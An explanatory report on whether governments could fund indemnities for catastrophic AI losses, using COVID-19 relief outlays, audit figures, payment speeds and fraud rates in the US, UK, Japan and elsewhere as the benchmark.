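# What COVID-19 spending shows about how much a government could pay after an AI catastrophe

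## Why look at the pandemic to judge what a government could pay after an AI catastrophe?

Researchers in law and insurance have proposed that governments indemnify the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning that the state would promise to pay claims the developers would otherwise owe. They argue that an accident with one of these systems, or deliberate misuse of it, could cause losses far beyond the developer's own assets and insurance. The state would then act as insurer of last resort, bearing losses too large for companies and private insurers. How much a state could pay depends more on public finance than on AI, and the COVID-19 pandemic provides extensive recent evidence. In 2020 and 2021, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and other rich countries committed about a sixth to a quarter of their gross domestic product (GDP, the value of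 everything a country produces in a year) to relief, and paid much of it out within months.

No single AI company is likely to have the money for a disaster on the scale that worries these researchers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the pandemic's cost to the United States. Someone might use an AI system to spread a deadlier virus, or to disable infrastructure over a wider area than a hurricane reaches. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expected $20 billion of revenue in 2025 and had yet to make a profit (Duffy, *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*). It was valued at $500 billion at the time, but victims could not have collected that sum, because a company's shares lose most of their value once it owes more than it can pay.

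Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Friedman concludes that victims then don't receive full compensation, and that the company has too little reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it owns. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage costs its owners $5 billion on average. A 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage costs them the same, even though the total expected damage is twenty times greater in the first case.

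Private insurance raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry first builds shared data and standards. For attacks with biological or chemical weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an AI system, they look to other institutions, including government backstops. One difficulty is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Insurers stay solvent because their customers rarely all suffer losses at once, but a defect in one widely used model could harm many customers at the same time. Several of these authors work in insurance and would gain from both a larger private market and a public backstop behind it, so their forecast for private cover is more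 likely to be too high than too low. Some insurers are currently excluding AI from their policies, which Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees as slowing the technology's use.

### Proposals for a public backstop

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers of large models to buy an indemnity from the government. The requirement applies above a threshold of "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer above the threshold pays a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do. Experts, including the developers, estimate in a regular survey how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model of a given size. To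 reward effort and honesty, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that gives higher scores to answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Because developers have a motive to understate the danger, the agency could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

Trout's main reason for having the state insure against an AI catastrophe is that it already does so in effect. Governments "cannot credibly commit" to letting a critical industry collapse or to leaving disaster victims without help. A minister can announce in advance that there will be no rescue, but that is very hard to stick to once there are actual victims who can vote. If that is right, the public already carries the risk and charges nothing for it. The prospect of a rescue also limits what companies stand to lose and so weakens their reasons to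 take care, an effect that Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A compulsory fee would at least put a price on the protection. The pandemic supports the claim about governments fairly well, since most of the relief rested on laws and schemes that legislatures and ministers drew up after the emergency began.

The fees might not build up into a reserve, because Trout recommends using them to help pay for safety research. After a catastrophe, the state would then have to pay victims mostly from general taxes and borrowing, and it could keep its promise only as far as it could raise money that way. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks.

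American nuclear power is the usual model for such schemes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, compensation for a reactor accident comes in layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. The operators of all the country's reactors then contribute to a second layer of about $13 billion or somewhat more, whichever of them had the accident. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what further help the public receives. The Act sets no amount for that help. The private layers would cover nearly all of a $15 billion accident but only between 1% and 2% of a $1 trillion one, and Congress would decide how much of the rest to pay.

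Trout objects that the nuclear scheme charged operators indemnity fees in proportion to a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely once they had built it. Other writers have focused on the middle layer. Friedman would make all the leading AI companies jointly liable for damages that one of them cannot pay, with larger shares for the riskier companies, so that each has a reason to watch the others. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer that would put the companies' own money at stake, enforce standards and review incidents. Either arrangement would raise the amount of damage at which the government has to start paying. In a disaster of the pandemic's size, the industry's share would still be small unless its wealth grew to a similar scale.

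Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the federal government to have the most severe AI risks priced in advance, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would give an estimate of the cost, but would not establish whether the Treasury could pay it.

### Catastrophe cover and data-centre guarantees

The idea of a public backstop reached a wide audience in November 2025, but it was confused with a different idea. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman replied that, given the size of the economic impact he expected from AI, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort".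 He added that he meant this differently from Cowen and did not expect the government to write the policies. Cowen said he thought the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, but he feared it would become the insurer of first resort. Altman said he did not want that either.

On the day the interview came out, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* event about a federal "backstop" for the company's investment in chips and data centres. Many people took the two remarks as one request. Friar withdrew the word "backstop". Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. He made an exception for loan guarantees to build semiconductor factories in the United States, according to Gizmodo's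 *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

Altman named no particular AI disaster in the interview. Cowen had asked about nuclear-style insurance, which pays for accidents, but Altman's own examples were financial crises and failing insurance companies. The exchange therefore suggests only that Altman expected the government to step in if something went wrong with AI on a large enough scale. He did not say what it would pay, to whom, or up to what limit.

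A loan guarantee for a data centre protects lenders if the borrower fails commercially, and the state can never lose more than the amount of the loan. An indemnity for a catastrophe protects members of the public, and its cost depends on how much harm occurs. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the White House of 18 November 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) is about financing, including loan guarantees, tax credits and the danger that OpenAI's debts would leave the government no choice but to step in. A refusal to rescue a badly run company, such as Sacks announced, doesn't determine whether the government would compensate victims of an attack or an accident. The government could still face both costs at once, because a disaster that discredited AI would also make it harder for AI companies to repay their lenders.

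### The pandemic as a test

All of these proposals leave open how much the state can pay. Ordinary disasters are too small to show this. Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in losses, which was a lot for one region but little relative to the federal budget. Wars have cost far more, but governments spread that spending over years and used it largely to buy weapons and pay soldiers. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments provided much of their support through loans, guarantees and share purchases, and later recovered a good part of the money.

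The pandemic is a closer precedent for an AI catastrophe. It struck almost every country within a few weeks, so governments had to find money quickly and borrow at the same time as everyone else. They sent much of the money straight to households and businesses, as they would have to do with compensation. Dozens of countries faced a similar shock and responded differently, so researchers can compare the results. Public auditors have also traced the spending in detail, including payments that went to the wrong people. The pandemic was also recent enough that a government today would rely on mostly the same tax systems, central banks and bond markets.

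Pandemic spending is a flawed test mainly because it was relief that legislatures chose to give, whereas an indemnity would pay compensation the state owed. With relief, a legislature decides who qualifies and how much each person receives, and it can stop when the cost becomes uncomfortable. Nobody was entitled to have their losses covered in full. Compensation is based on the claimant's loss, and someone with a valid claim can take it to court even if the total has become ruinous. A family that lost its main earner in 2020 might have received the same payment as the family next door. Under a liability claim, it would be owed damages for the death itself, probably in the millions of dollars.

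This difference distorts the comparison in more than one direction. Legislatures stopped when they judged that they had given enough, so the pandemic totals may be less than they could have paid. But flat payments are quick because nobody has to prove a loss, and officials assessing millions of individual claims would work more slowly. A government could reduce the difference by capping its indemnity in law, but if losses exceeded the cap, victims would again have to ask for relief.

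### Budget terms

*Payout capacity* here means the most a government could pay out within a given time without losing access to borrowing or causing inflation it would not accept. The time limit matters because a sum that is easy to raise over twenty years may be impossible to raise in one. The inflation limit matters because a country that borrows in its own currency can always create more money, but it cannot as easily create the food, housing and medical care that people want to buy with it.

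Pandemic budgets combine commitments that use up very different amounts of this capacity per dollar. Suppose a government announces $200 of help for a small business, made up of a $100 cheque and a guarantee on a $100 bank loan. Duffy compares such a guarantee to a parent's signature on a child's lease, because the government pays only if the borrower does not.

| | $100 cheque | $100 loan guarantee |
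|---|---|---|
| Amount announced | $100 | $100 |
| Paid if the business repays its loan | $100 | $0 |
| Paid if the business defaults with $60 still owing | $100 | $60 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) category | above the line | below the line and guarantees |

The IMF uses *above-the-line measures* to mean extra spending and forgone revenue, such as grants and tax cuts, which raise the deficit directly. *Below-the-line measures and guarantees* are loans, purchases of shares, and promises to cover other people's debts. The government pays out cash when it makes a direct loan, but the borrower owes that money back, so the government loses money only if the borrower fails to repay.

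An *obligation* is a government's legally binding commitment to pay, and an *outlay* is money it has actually paid, which American auditors also call an expenditure. If officials approve the $100 grant in December and send the cheque in March, the obligation dates from December and the outlay from March. A government may announce money long before either date, and some announced money is never paid.

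Economists usually measure the debt burden a disaster leaves with the *debt-to-GDP ratio*, which is government debt divided by a year's national output. A disaster raises the ratio by increasing debt and reducing output. If a country owes 100% of GDP and borrows another 15% of GDP to pay for relief, its ratio reaches 115% if output holds steady. If output also falls by 5%, the ratio rises to 121%.

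An AI indemnity would start in the right-hand column of the table and move to the left-hand column if a catastrophe happened. Until then it would cost the state nothing, like a guarantee on a loan that the borrower is repaying. Once claims came in, the state would have to pay them and would get no asset in return. The pandemic figures that best match an indemnity are therefore outlays on above-the-line measures, which are much smaller than the totals that governments announced.

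## How much did governments promise, and how much did they pay?

The IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists the fiscal measures that 187 economies had announced or taken by 27 September 2021. The worldwide total was about $16.9 trillion, or 16.4% of global GDP in 2020. Above-the-line measures, meaning additional spending and forgone revenue, made up $10.8 trillion of this (Nakata 2023, *Emergency Economic Response and Evaluation in the COVID-19 Crisis*). The other $6.1 trillion consisted of loans, share purchases and guarantees.

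| Country | Above-the-line measures (% of GDP) | Loans, share purchases and guarantees (% of GDP) | Total (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19.3 | 16.7 | 36.0 |
| Japan | 16.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Germany | 15.3 | 27.8 | 43.1 |
| Italy | 10.9 | 35.3 | 46.2 |
| Argentina | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

Italy has the largest total in the table but the smallest above-the-line figure of the five rich countries, while the United States has the smallest total of the five and the largest above-the-line figure. Much of this difference comes from how each country helped its businesses. The American government offered small firms loans that it could later forgive, so the IMF counts most of that help as spending. Italy and Germany mainly promised to cover banks' losses on their lending.

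In other rich countries, above-the-line measures came to 18.4% of GDP in Australia, 9.6% in France, 8.4% in Spain and 6.4% in South Korea. Only the biggest spenders therefore reached the range of a sixth to a quarter of GDP. Poorer states such as Argentina generally spent even less, partly because they had less tax revenue.

The IMF warns against using the database to compare economies, because each country's response depended on its circumstances. The figures cover only new decisions, and leave out benefits that rise automatically when people lose their jobs. Germany already had a scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, that pays part of the wages of employees on reduced hours. The IMF counts only the part of its cost that resulted from changes to the rules. The United States had to pass laws to expand its unemployment insurance, and the IMF counts that expansion. Some of the ten-point gap between the two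 countries in the first column therefore reflects differences in the programs they already had.

The American row also covers only the federal government, while the German row includes measures by the states. The IMF lists postponed taxes separately because the government expects to collect them later. In Canada, postponed taxes came to 3.9% of GDP, on top of above-the-line measures of 15.9%.

Because the database leaves out automatic benefits, it understates the total strain on a government's budget, which also matters for estimating how much a government could pay. A government has to fund ordinary unemployment benefits in the same months as emergency relief. If an AI catastrophe put people out of work, the government would likewise have to pay those benefits on top of any compensation.

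### The cost of loans and guarantees

Italy's government first announced a ceiling of about €579 billion (35% of GDP) on its loan guarantees, which it hoped would unlock more than €750 billion of credit. According to a note in the IMF's database, the guarantees under contract came to about a quarter of that ceiling, or roughly €145 billion (9% of GDP). The state would owe money on these only if borrowers defaulted.

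Two state-affiliated Japanese lenders, Japan Finance Corporation and Shoko Chukin Bank, made ¥21.87 trillion of special pandemic loans between January 2020 and March 2023. Japan's Board of Audit, which examines the government's accounts, found that the lenders could not collect ¥69.7 billion, or 0.3% of the amount lent, and that just over ¥1 trillion, or nearly 5%, was at risk of non-payment (The Japan Times, 2023).

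If the loans behind 5% of Italy's contracted guarantees defaulted and the state covered the whole loss, it would pay about €7 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. That is about an eightieth of the announced ceiling, which was 35% of GDP. Defaults could be higher than in Japan, particularly where banks did little checking before they lent, but even a 20% default rate would cost the state €29 billion, or 1.8% of GDP.

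The guarantees show that banks trusted the Italian state enough to lend relying on its promise. But Italy never had to raise €579 billion, so the figure doesn't prove that it could have. An indemnity for an AI catastrophe would be like a guarantee on which most borrowers defaulted at once, and no large guarantee scheme faced that during the pandemic.

### The United States

The IMF puts US above-the-line measures at $5.33 trillion. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts $4.65 trillion. Both totals come mainly from the same six relief laws, passed in 2020 and 2021. The largest were the CARES Act of March 2020 and the American Rescue Plan of March 2021, which cost about $1.9 trillion each by the IMF's figures.

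Taxes and health insurance account for most of the $680 billion difference. The IMF includes $443 billion of forgone revenue. GAO (2025) leaves out several tax breaks, including the postponement of payroll taxes and a credit for employers that kept their staff. It also leaves out increases in Medicare and Medicaid spending, the public health insurance programmes mainly for older and poorer Americans. The IMF includes $179 billion for these and related programmes under a single law.

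Together, the forgone revenue and the extra health spending come to $622 billion. This total probably matches the $680 billion gap less closely than it appears to, because the IMF's forgone revenue includes some tax rebates that the government may have paid out as cheques, which GAO counts as spending. The IMF also relied largely on estimates of what the laws would cost, whereas GAO used the amounts that agencies later reported to the Treasury, minus funding that Congress had since cancelled.

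By 31 March 2025, federal agencies had obligated $4.59 trillion of the $4.65 trillion and had paid out $4.51 trillion, or 97%. Another $23.6 billion was still available for new obligations, and $41.9 billion had expired, most of it for food assistance.

| Programme or fund | Paid by March 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Economic Impact Payments (direct payments to households) | 860.5 |
| Small-business loan programmes, mainly the Paycheck Protection Program | 828.0 |
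| Unemployment insurance | 687.3 |
| State and Local Fiscal Recovery Funds | 349.8 |
| Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund | 305.9 |
| Education Stabilization Fund | 272.1 |
| Coronavirus Relief Fund | 149.8 |
| Food assistance | 102.7 |
| Refundable tax credits | 98.4 |
| More than 300 other accounts | 850.9 |
| Total | 4,505.4 |

More than half of the money went to households, small businesses and the unemployed through the first three programmes in the table. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, private lenders made loans that the government could forgive if the business used the money mainly for its payroll. Agencies record the estimated long-term cost of such loans to the government as spending, so the $828 billion is mostly an estimate of what the government would lose on them. It therefore belongs with grants rather than with Italy's guarantees.

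Some of the smaller figures are less certain. The Department of Agriculture told GAO that it had misreported food assistance, and later gave a figure of $119.2 billion. The six laws also put money into the general fund for disaster relief, from which the government had paid $85.9 billion. The Department of Homeland Security, which draws on other appropriations for the same fund, reports $120.5 billion in pandemic payments. Using the two departments' figures would add about $50 billion, or 1% of the total.

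The IMF's percentages are based on an American GDP of about $20.9 trillion, so recorded payments of $4.51 trillion equal 21.6% of GDP. Adding all the forgone revenue and extra health spending in the IMF's count would raise this to 24.5%. Tax rebates may be counted twice in that total, so the true cost probably lies between the two figures. The lower figure, which covers outlays, is the better benchmark for an indemnity.

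### The United Kingdom

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, tracked the cost of each British pandemic measure until June 2022, when the Treasury took over the tracker. In May 2026, in what it expects to be the final edition, HM Treasury (2026) put the lifetime cost of all measures at £385 billion, of which departments had already spent £380 billion. The government and the Bank of England also had a net £66 billion in loans and guarantees, which the tracker reports separately.

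The largest items on the IMF's list include a scheme that paid the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, income support for the self-employed and £100 billion for health care. The IMF put all above-the-line measures at £407 billion, 6% more than the Treasury's figure for lifetime cost. A difference of this size is unsurprising, because the IMF was counting announced measures in 2021, when some schemes were still running.

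The tracker shows gross costs, meaning the full cost of each measure, even where the money came out of an existing budget. If a department cancelled a £10 million project and spent the money on testing for the virus, the tracker would record £10 million of pandemic spending, although the department had spent no more in total than planned. The £380 billion therefore overstates how much the pandemic added to public spending.

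Other gaps in the tracker make the total too low. The total includes the money that central government allocated to local authorities and to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not any extra spending they decided on themselves. Some departments have merged pandemic work into their normal budgets and no longer report it separately, and seven measures have no spending figure. The National Audit Office has not audited the data that the Treasury added.

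The estimated lifetime cost fell slightly from £376 billion in 2022 to £373 billion in 2023, but had risen by £11 billion by 2026. Higher health spending explains much of the increase. A further £3.8 billion came from expected losses on the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which offered small businesses loans of £2,000 to £50,000 and guaranteed banks the full amount.

These losses took years to appear because borrowers paid no interest or fees in the first year and had up to six years to repay. A business that borrowed in 2020 could keep up its repayments until 2024 and then fail. Until then, the Treasury could only estimate the loss. The tracker's lifetime total includes the estimated cost of writing off bad loans, which officials revise as they learn how many businesses have stopped paying. Between 2023 and 2026, recorded spending on the scheme rose by £4.9 billion.

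Most of the lending did not become a cost to the state. The IMF had recorded £353 billion of British loans and guarantees in 2021. The tracker's total for loans issued or guaranteed was £111 billion in 2022, less than a third of that, and had fallen to £66 billion by 2026, mainly because of repayments. The government expects to spend only about £5 billion more on all its remaining pandemic measures, mostly to cover losses on loans. The £380 billion includes the losses it has already paid.

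That £380 billion is 18.0% of GDP, using the IMF's figure of about £2.1 trillion for the British economy. This is close to the 19.3% in the IMF's table, so for Britain the above-the-line total was a good guide to later payments.

### Japan

The gap between what the government announced and what it paid was wider in Japan than in the United States or the United Kingdom. On 7 April 2020, the day it declared a state of emergency, the Japanese government adopted measures with a "project scale" of ¥108 trillion. A second package on 27 May brought the total to ¥230 trillion, according to the API Independent Investigation Commission (2025), an inquiry into Japan's handling of the pandemic. That total was about 43% of GDP.

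Project scale includes spending by private companies and lending by state-affiliated banks as well as government spending. *Japan's COVID-19 response*, an analysis by the asset manager AXA IM, excluded the private spending and the lending, which left ¥57.6 trillion of additional spending, or 10.6% of GDP. It then excluded other financial support and money that the government was holding in reserve, and estimated the direct stimulus at the remaining ¥30.7 trillion, or 5.5% of GDP. For the same two packages, project scale is almost eight times the estimated direct stimulus.

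Parliament provided the ¥57.6 trillion in two supplementary budgets, worth ¥25.7 trillion and ¥31.9 trillion, which added to the ordinary budget for the fiscal year from April 2020 to March 2021. A third, passed in January 2021, was worth ¥19.2 trillion and brought the total to about ¥77 trillion. The third budget also cut some existing spending, so Nakata puts its net addition at ¥15.4 trillion. Together, the three budgets raised planned spending by ¥73 trillion.

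Ministries could not spend all of this in time. The Board of Audit examined 770 infection-control and economic-relief projects from fiscal years 2019 and 2020. Jiji Press' *税の無駄2108億円 コロナで件数減、20年度決算報告* (2021), a news report on the Board's findings, gives them a combined budget of ¥65 trillion, of which ministries had spent ¥42 trillion by March 2021. Roughly a third of the budget was still unspent. Ministries carried ¥21 trillion over into the next year, and about ¥1 trillion lapsed.

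The Japanese Ministry of Finance's accounts for the whole government that year show the same problem. Of the ¥182.3 trillion available in the main budget, ministries spent ¥147.6 trillion, carried over ¥30.8 trillion and let ¥3.9 trillion lapse. The previous record carryover was ¥7.6 trillion in fiscal 2012, after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Jiji Press' *予算繰り越し、30兆円 過去最大、コロナ補正執行遅れ* (2021) lists the largest delayed items, including ¥6.4 trillion for interest-free loans to small firms, ¥3.3 trillion for restaurants that agreed to shorten their opening hours and ¥1.3 trillion for a campaign to encourage domestic travel.

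Ministries can still pay out money they carry over, so the Board's finding describes the position only at one date. But they did not catch up quickly. In fiscal 2021 they carried over another ¥22.4 trillion, mostly pandemic money, and did not need a further ¥6.3 trillion (Kajimoto and Yamaguchi 2022, Reuters).

*新型コロナウイルス感染症対策関連予算の執行状況等について* (2024), a survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, covers 763 pandemic projects in the fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Their budgets totaled ¥105.7 trillion, with amounts that appeared in more than one year counted once. Ministries spent ¥91.5 trillion by March 2023 and another ¥1.2 trillion of carried-over money by that December, or 88% of the total. About ¥10 trillion lapsed. The survey excludes projects for which ministries did not record pandemic spending separately.

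| Measure of Japan's response | Amount (¥ trillion) | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Project scale of the April and May 2020 packages | 230 | 43 |
| Three supplementary budgets for fiscal 2020 | 77 | 14 |
| Budget for the 770 projects in the Board of Audit's review | 65 | 12 |
| Spent on those projects by March 2021 | 42 | 8 |
| Budget for the 763 projects of fiscal 2019–2022 | 106 | 20 |
| Spent on those projects by December 2023 | 93 | 17 |
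| The same, without two large lending programmes | 82 | 15 |

The share of the budget that ministries spent varied greatly between projects. They paid out 99% of the ¥12.9 trillion budgeted for a flat payment of ¥100,000 to every resident. The Cabinet Office spent none of the ¥2.3 trillion it had set aside for local governments that asked businesses to restrict their activity, and the allocation lapsed. The cost of the flat payment was easy to predict because it went to everyone, whereas the cost of the local grants depended on how often governors imposed restrictions and how many businesses complied.

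Japan's parliament had approved the lapsed money, and ministries gave it up because they had found fewer uses for it than they expected. The lapse therefore does not show that Japan had reached the limit of what it could pay. Under an indemnity, a government might again set aside too much, or it might set aside too little and have to ask parliament for more.

Some of the ¥93 trillion went to lending. The Finance Ministry spent ¥8.3 trillion on helping businesses get credit through private banks and state-affiliated lenders, and the Health Ministry spent ¥2.0 trillion on emergency loans to individuals. The state can recover much of this money if the borrowers repay. Without these two items, spending was about ¥82 trillion, or 15% of GDP. Adding back the ¥1 trillion of business loans that the auditors considered at risk would raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points.

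Japan's final payments are close to the 16.7% of GDP in the IMF's table partly by coincidence. The IMF stopped counting in September 2021, while the Cabinet Office's survey includes money from later budgets. Spending on newer programmes therefore offset some of the shortfall in the early ones.

### Money paid as a share of GDP

Money counts as paid in these audits once it leaves the government department responsible for it, even if it has not yet reached the person or business it is meant for. The American total includes about $500 billion for state, local and tribal governments, whether or not they have used it. HM Treasury also counts transfers from a department to other public bodies as spending.

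Japan's vaccine purchases show how far payments can fall short of the money set aside. The Health Ministry paid ¥2.45 trillion into a vaccine fund, but only ¥1.46 trillion had reached manufacturers by March 2022, according to *令和４年度決算検査報告の概要* (Yoshida 2024), a presentation by a Board of Audit official. It is reasonable to count the full amount when estimating how much a government could pay, because Japan had to raise all of it, but victims waiting for compensation can use only the money that reaches them.

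Each share below is several years of payments divided by a single year's GDP. The payments include money that went to the wrong people, which was a substantial sum in the United States.

| Country | Money paid | Period | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.51 trillion | to March 2025 | 22% |
| United Kingdom | £380 billion | to May 2026 | 18% |
| Japan | ¥82 trillion | to December 2023 | 15% |
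| Germany (estimate) | €480 billion | measures announced by September 2021 | 14% |
| Italy (estimate) | €165 billion | measures announced by September 2021 | 10% |

The German and Italian figures assume that these governments carried out 88% to 97% of their above-the-line measures, because Japan and the United States spent those shares of their budgets. The table uses the middle of that range. Both figures include tax cuts, which made up about a fifth of Germany's above-the-line total, and exclude losses on guarantees. If Italy lost 5% of its contracted guarantees, its figure would still round to 10% or 11% of GDP, compared with the 46% it had announced.

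## How quickly did the money arrive, and how much was lost to fraud?

Governments paid these sums over periods of up to six years. Someone who has lost a home or the family's main earner needs money within weeks, and a government that pays within weeks has to borrow the money just as quickly.

Congress passed four relief laws in March and April 2020, providing about $2.6 trillion. By 30 June, roughly three months after the CARES Act, federal agencies had paid out $1.3 trillion, according to GAO figures published by HSToday, a homeland security news site. That was half the money and about 6% of a year's GDP. GAO's preliminary figures for the end of July cover six large spending areas.

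| Spending area | Provided ($ billion) | Paid by 31 July 2020 ($ billion) | Share paid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Relief Fund (state, local and tribal governments) | 150.0 | 149.5 | 100 |
| Economic Impact Payments (household cheques) | 282.0 | 273.5 | 97 |
| Unemployment insurance | 376.4 | 296.8 | 79 |
| Business loan programmes | 687.3 | 522.2 | 76 |
| Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund | 231.7 | 95.9 | 41 |
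| Economic stabilisation and distressed sectors | 500.0 | 19.2 | 4 |

The last row makes officials look slower than they were. Congress set aside most of that $500 billion to back emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and far fewer borrowers came forward than Congress had planned for. The health fund is a better example of slow spending, because agencies had to decide what to buy and which hospitals to support before they could pay anyone.

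The first row has the opposite problem, because the states still had to spend the money after they received it. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026) tracks the larger State and Local Fiscal Recovery Funds of March 2021. By 31 March 2025, states had spent 80% of their share and local governments 84%, which left about $60 billion unspent. They have until 31 December 2026 to spend the rest. Most of the spending replaced lost tax revenue, so even the money that was spent often went into ordinary budgets and not to people the pandemic had harmed.

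British spending built up more gradually. *COVID-19 cost tracker update* (2022), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, lists the totals from the first four editions of the National Audit Office's tracker. The last row below comes from the Treasury's final edition.

| Edition of the tracker | Expected lifetime cost (£ billion) | Spent so far (£ billion) | Spent, as share of one year's GDP (%) |
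|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 210 | 70 | 3.3 |
| January 2021 | 271 | 116 | 5.5 |
| May 2021 | 372 | 172 | 8.2 |
| September 2021 | 370 | 261 | 12.4 |
| May 2026 | 385 | 380 | 18.0 |

By May 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, departments had spent less than half of the expected cost. But the expected cost was rising as ministers extended old schemes and added new ones. Between January and May 2021 it rose by £101 billion, while spending rose by £56 billion. The early spending figures are probably also too low. In its previous report on the tracker, *COVID 19* (2021), the Public Accounts Committee complained that several departments could not give a complete account of their pandemic costs. Some of the £89 billion rise in reported spending in the four months after May may therefore be late reporting.

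Even with that allowance, the United States paid faster. Its agencies paid out 6% of GDP in about three months, while the British total was 3.3% almost six months after the pandemic began. The way American accounts treat forgivable loans and transfers to states exaggerates the gap somewhat.

### What made some payments fast

The American payments to households were the quickest of the large schemes. The president signed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, already had people's names, incomes and often account numbers from their tax returns, so most people did not have to apply. Most adults received $1,200, and high earners received less.

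The same records determined whom the scheme missed. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2025), the IRS later identified nearly 9 million people who had not received a payment and wrote to tell them how to request one. The IRS also paid more than $1.6 billion, or 0.6% of the money sent by the end of July, to people who had died, because the law did not let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury. A Treasury official told GAO that the government had recovered nearly 70% of this, though GAO could not verify the figure.

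Japan's ¥100,000 payment was also a flat amount, so officials didn't have to assess losses, but the government had no list linking residents to bank accounts. Municipalities posted forms to households and checked the account details on the returned forms, often by hand. The government funded the payment in late April 2020. The first households received their money in May, and many others waited until June or July.

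Nakata, drawing on work by the IMF, gives the main argument for universal payments in an emergency. A government can in principle give more people adequate help by targeting those who have lost income. But if millions lose income in the same month, they all apply at once, and the offices that process applications cannot keep up. A universal payment can support people until the offices catch up.

The United Kingdom had to build its wage-support scheme, known as furlough, from nothing, although 23 of the rich countries in the OECD already had something similar. The chancellor announced the scheme on 20 March 2020, the tax authority opened it to claims on 20 April, and the first money arrived within about a week. The authority could do this in five weeks because British employers already report each employee's pay to it every time they run the payroll. It also had far fewer applicants than beneficiaries,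 because it dealt only with employers, who passed the money on.

American unemployment benefit had none of these advantages. Each state runs its own system under its own rules, and GAO found that many of the states' computers were out of date. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020. Even in June and July, about 1.4 million people a week made a new claim, six and a half times the average for 2019. Congress added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit and chose a flat sum partly because many state systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. States began paying this supplement in April. Self-employed workers, who had not previously qualified for benefits, often waited until May or later because states had no wage records for them and had to set up a new programme.

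| Scheme | Approved | First payments | Records already available | Who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household cheques | 27 March 2020 | mid-April | tax returns | most people did not need to |
| US unemployment supplement | 27 March 2020 | April, later for the self-employed | state wage records, but none for the self-employed | each worker |
| UK furlough | 20 March 2020 (announcement) | late April | payroll reports | employers |
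| Japan's ¥100,000 payment | late April 2020 | May | register of residents, without bank accounts | each household |

Both countries lent to businesses through commercial banks because banks already had branches, staff and business customers. British banks made around 800,000 Bounce Back Loans in the scheme's first month, and many firms had the money within days of applying. *Boris Johnson’s government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable* (Ross and Kehoe, 2026) reports that the government achieved this speed by telling banks to drop their usual credit checks and accept what applicants said about their turnover. Banks risked no losses by agreeing because the loans were fully guaranteed.

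### Fraud and error

The head of the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that ran the scheme, warned ministers in writing before they went ahead. The letter said that relying on applicants' own declarations left the scheme "vulnerable to abuse by individuals and by participants in organised crime", and that many honest borrowers would be unable to repay. One businessman, whom a court had banned from running companies, borrowed £300,000 through six applications in his wife's name, inflating turnover each time to get the £50,000 maximum. A lender that asked for accounts would probably have turned him down.

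By December 2026 the scheme had cost taxpayers £11.9 billion, about a quarter of the £46 billion that banks had lent. Ross and Kehoe attribute hundreds of millions of pounds of this to suspected fraud and most of the rest to firms that went bankrupt. This split is uncertain because, where nobody checked a firm's turnover in 2020, it is hard to establish years later whether the owner lied or the business simply failed.

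Researchers know more about fraud in American unemployment benefits, although their estimates are far apart. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. Those benefits came to about $900 billion, well above the federal relief money alone, because they include the ordinary benefits that states would have paid anyway. GAO checked the claimants in a sample of payments against other federal databases for signs of fraud, then used a statistical model of claims and economic conditions to estimate fraud in the rest. The range allows for sampling error and for doubt about whether suspicious payments were fraudulent.

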